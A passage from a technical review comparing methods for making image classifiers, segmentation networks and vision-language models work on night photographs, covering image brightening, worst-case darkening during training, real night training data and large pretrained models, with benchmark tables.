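A network trained on daytime photographs can be used at night without retraining if a program first brightens each photograph. In Luo's tests, the best such program gave 58.7% accuracy on CODaN. Newer programs do slightly better. *IA-CLAHE* (Otsuka, Shoji and colleagues, 2026) increases contrast by spreading out a picture's pixel values, and a small network sets how far to spread them. This raised night accuracy from 50.1% to 60.3% but lowered daytime accuracy from 81.2% to 80.4%. *From Enhancement to Understanding* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) brightens pictures with a diffusion model, which raised accuracy from 53.2% to 60.9%.

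All of these remain below Luo's 65.9%, a result from 2023, and far below the roughly 80% that such networks reach by day.

Brightening the photographs has been less reliable for street scenes. Luo's team tried six methods, and all of them lowered the scores on both collections, which the team attributes to the many light sources in such scenes. *Boosting Fidelity for Pre-Trained-Diffusion-Based Low-Light Image Enhancement via Condition Refinement* (2025), which also used RefineNet, reports best scores of 28.4 on Dark Zurich and 29.5 on Nighttime Driving. Luo's version of RefineNet scored higher on the unprocessed photographs.

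Wang and Zeng's team ran the most useful direct comparison, on faces in the dark and on 34 night street photographs from BDD100K. The comparison includes DAI-Net, a 2024 method that trains on daytime pictures paired with artificially darkened copies, according to *QRetinex-Net* (2025). DAI-Net doesn't search for the most harmful darkening.

| Method | Finding faces | Labelling streets |
|---|---|---|
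| Daytime training only | 16.1 | 11.4 |
| Colour-invariant layer | 18.4 | 17.6 |
| Worst-case darkening | 25.7 | 18.6 |
| DAI-Net | 28.0 | 18.2 |
| Diffusion brightening | 29.4 | 20.1 |

Luo's method helps in both tasks, but DAI-Net beats it on faces and roughly matches it on streets. With only 34 street photographs, the differences among the four methods in the last column could easily be due to chance. The team chose unusually dark photographs, and brightening suits these better than it suits streets full of lamps.

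### Real night photographs in training

Artificial darkness matters most when there are no night photographs to train on. Night photographs of streets are now easy to get, and training on them helps far more. *Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving under Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) compares a network trained on Cityscapes with one trained on ACDC, whose labelled photographs show streets at night and in fog, rain and snow. Training on ACDC instead of Cityscapes raises the score from 11.5 to 50.6 on Dark Zurich and from 19.2 to 55.8 on Nighttime Driving. The starting scores are much lower than Luo's, which makes the gains look larger, but the final scores are also about 10 points higher than his.

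Traffic signs show a similar pattern. *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) reports that three models trained on daytime signs largely failed to detect signs at night. Detection recovered when the team added night photographs to the training data. They controlled for the amount of data, so a larger training set doesn't explain the recovery.

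*Zero Shot Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation by Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) uses an image-editing model to generate night pictures for training. It gains 6.2 points on real night streets without training on any real night photographs, but the editing model sometimes blurred objects or changed their appearance too much. The generative relighting tools that attackers use carry the same risk.

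Recent results on Dark Zurich vary widely, partly because teams use different photographs from it. *PEPR* (2026) trains on daytime pictures and simulated signals from a camera that records changes in brightness. *Ultra* (2026) and *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) both adapt a network with unlabelled night photographs and reach 52.8. *Rein++* (2025) also adapts with unlabelled night photographs, but uses much larger pretrained models.

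| Method | Night photographs in training | Part of Dark Zurich | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case darkening, 2023 | None | Test | 40.2 |
| Diffusion brightening, 2025 | None | Test | 28.4 |
| *Rein++*, 2025 | Unlabelled | Test | 70.9 to 71.5 |
| *PEPR*, 2026 | None | Validation | 20.3 |
| *Ultra*, 2026 | Unlabelled | Validation | 52.8 |

*PEPR* improves on its starting score by only 0.7 points. The 30-point lead of *Rein++* over worst-case darkening comes from both a better model and real night photographs. MIC, an older method, scored 60.2 with unlabelled night photographs, so the newer models probably account for about 11 points of that lead.

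### Large pretrained models

Large models also do well at night without being fine-tuned on night photographs of streets. A *Rein++* model trained on Cityscapes scores 70.6 on ACDC's night photographs, against 52.7 for HGFormer, a specialised method from 2023. But its pretraining used a huge collection of images, surely including some taken at night, so the result doesn't show how well a model trained only on daylight images would do.

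Night is still this model's hardest condition. It scores 76.4 in fog, 78.2 in rain and 79.5 in snow. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ICM*, report that adapted models still confuse sky, trees and buildings on dark nights, even when they use the newer pretrained model DINOv3. This fits with the reversal of brightness at night, since a black sky lacks the brightness that most easily identifies it by day.

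Models that answer questions about pictures also have trouble at night. In *SynDORBench* (2026), no model reached 0.8 at night on a scale where 1 is perfect, although many did by day. Brightening the pictures recovered part of the loss. The best models overall were small versions of Google's Gemma 3, from 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

Nobody seems to have published a test of Luo's darkening on a large pretrained model. The closest evidence comes from AdvStyle, which trains on harmful changes to the average and spread of each colour. *Rein++* and *Stronger, Steadier & Superior* (2025) both combined it with DINOv2, a pretrained model with about 300 million parameters. "Frozen" means the pretrained part of the model didn't change during training.

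| Source of result | Training images | Test images | Model | Without AdvStyle | With AdvStyle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rein++* | Cityscapes | ACDC | Fully trained | 68.9 | 70.8 |
| *Rein++* | Cityscapes | ACDC | Frozen | 71.5 | 71.8 |
| *Rein++* | Video game | Three street collections | Fully trained | 61.7 | 62.8 |
| *Rein++* | Video game | Three street collections | Frozen | 65.6 | 66.2 |
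| *Stronger, Steadier & Superior* | Video game | Three street collections | Fully trained | 61.7 | 60.4 |
| *Stronger, Steadier & Superior* | Video game | Three street collections | Frozen | 61.1 | 60.1 |

The training has a small effect, and on the same task it helps in one paper and hurts in the other. Only the ACDC rows include a substantial share of night photographs, about a quarter of the test images. Freezing the model requires no search and improves the ACDC results more than adding AdvStyle to a fully trained model does.

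Depth information helped more. *Stronger, Steadier & Superior* added estimates of how far away each part of the scene is, and a redesigned final stage, to DINOv2. This raised its score on ACDC's night photographs from 55.9 to 60.4 without any adversarial lighting.

Worst-case darkening might still raise a large model's score by a point or two, as it did for ResNet-18. A fair test would be to train three copies of the same pretrained model, one each with gamma, random and worst-case darkening, and score them only on night photographs. The gamma version is an essential control because its single fixed formula gave about 85% of the gain in 2023.
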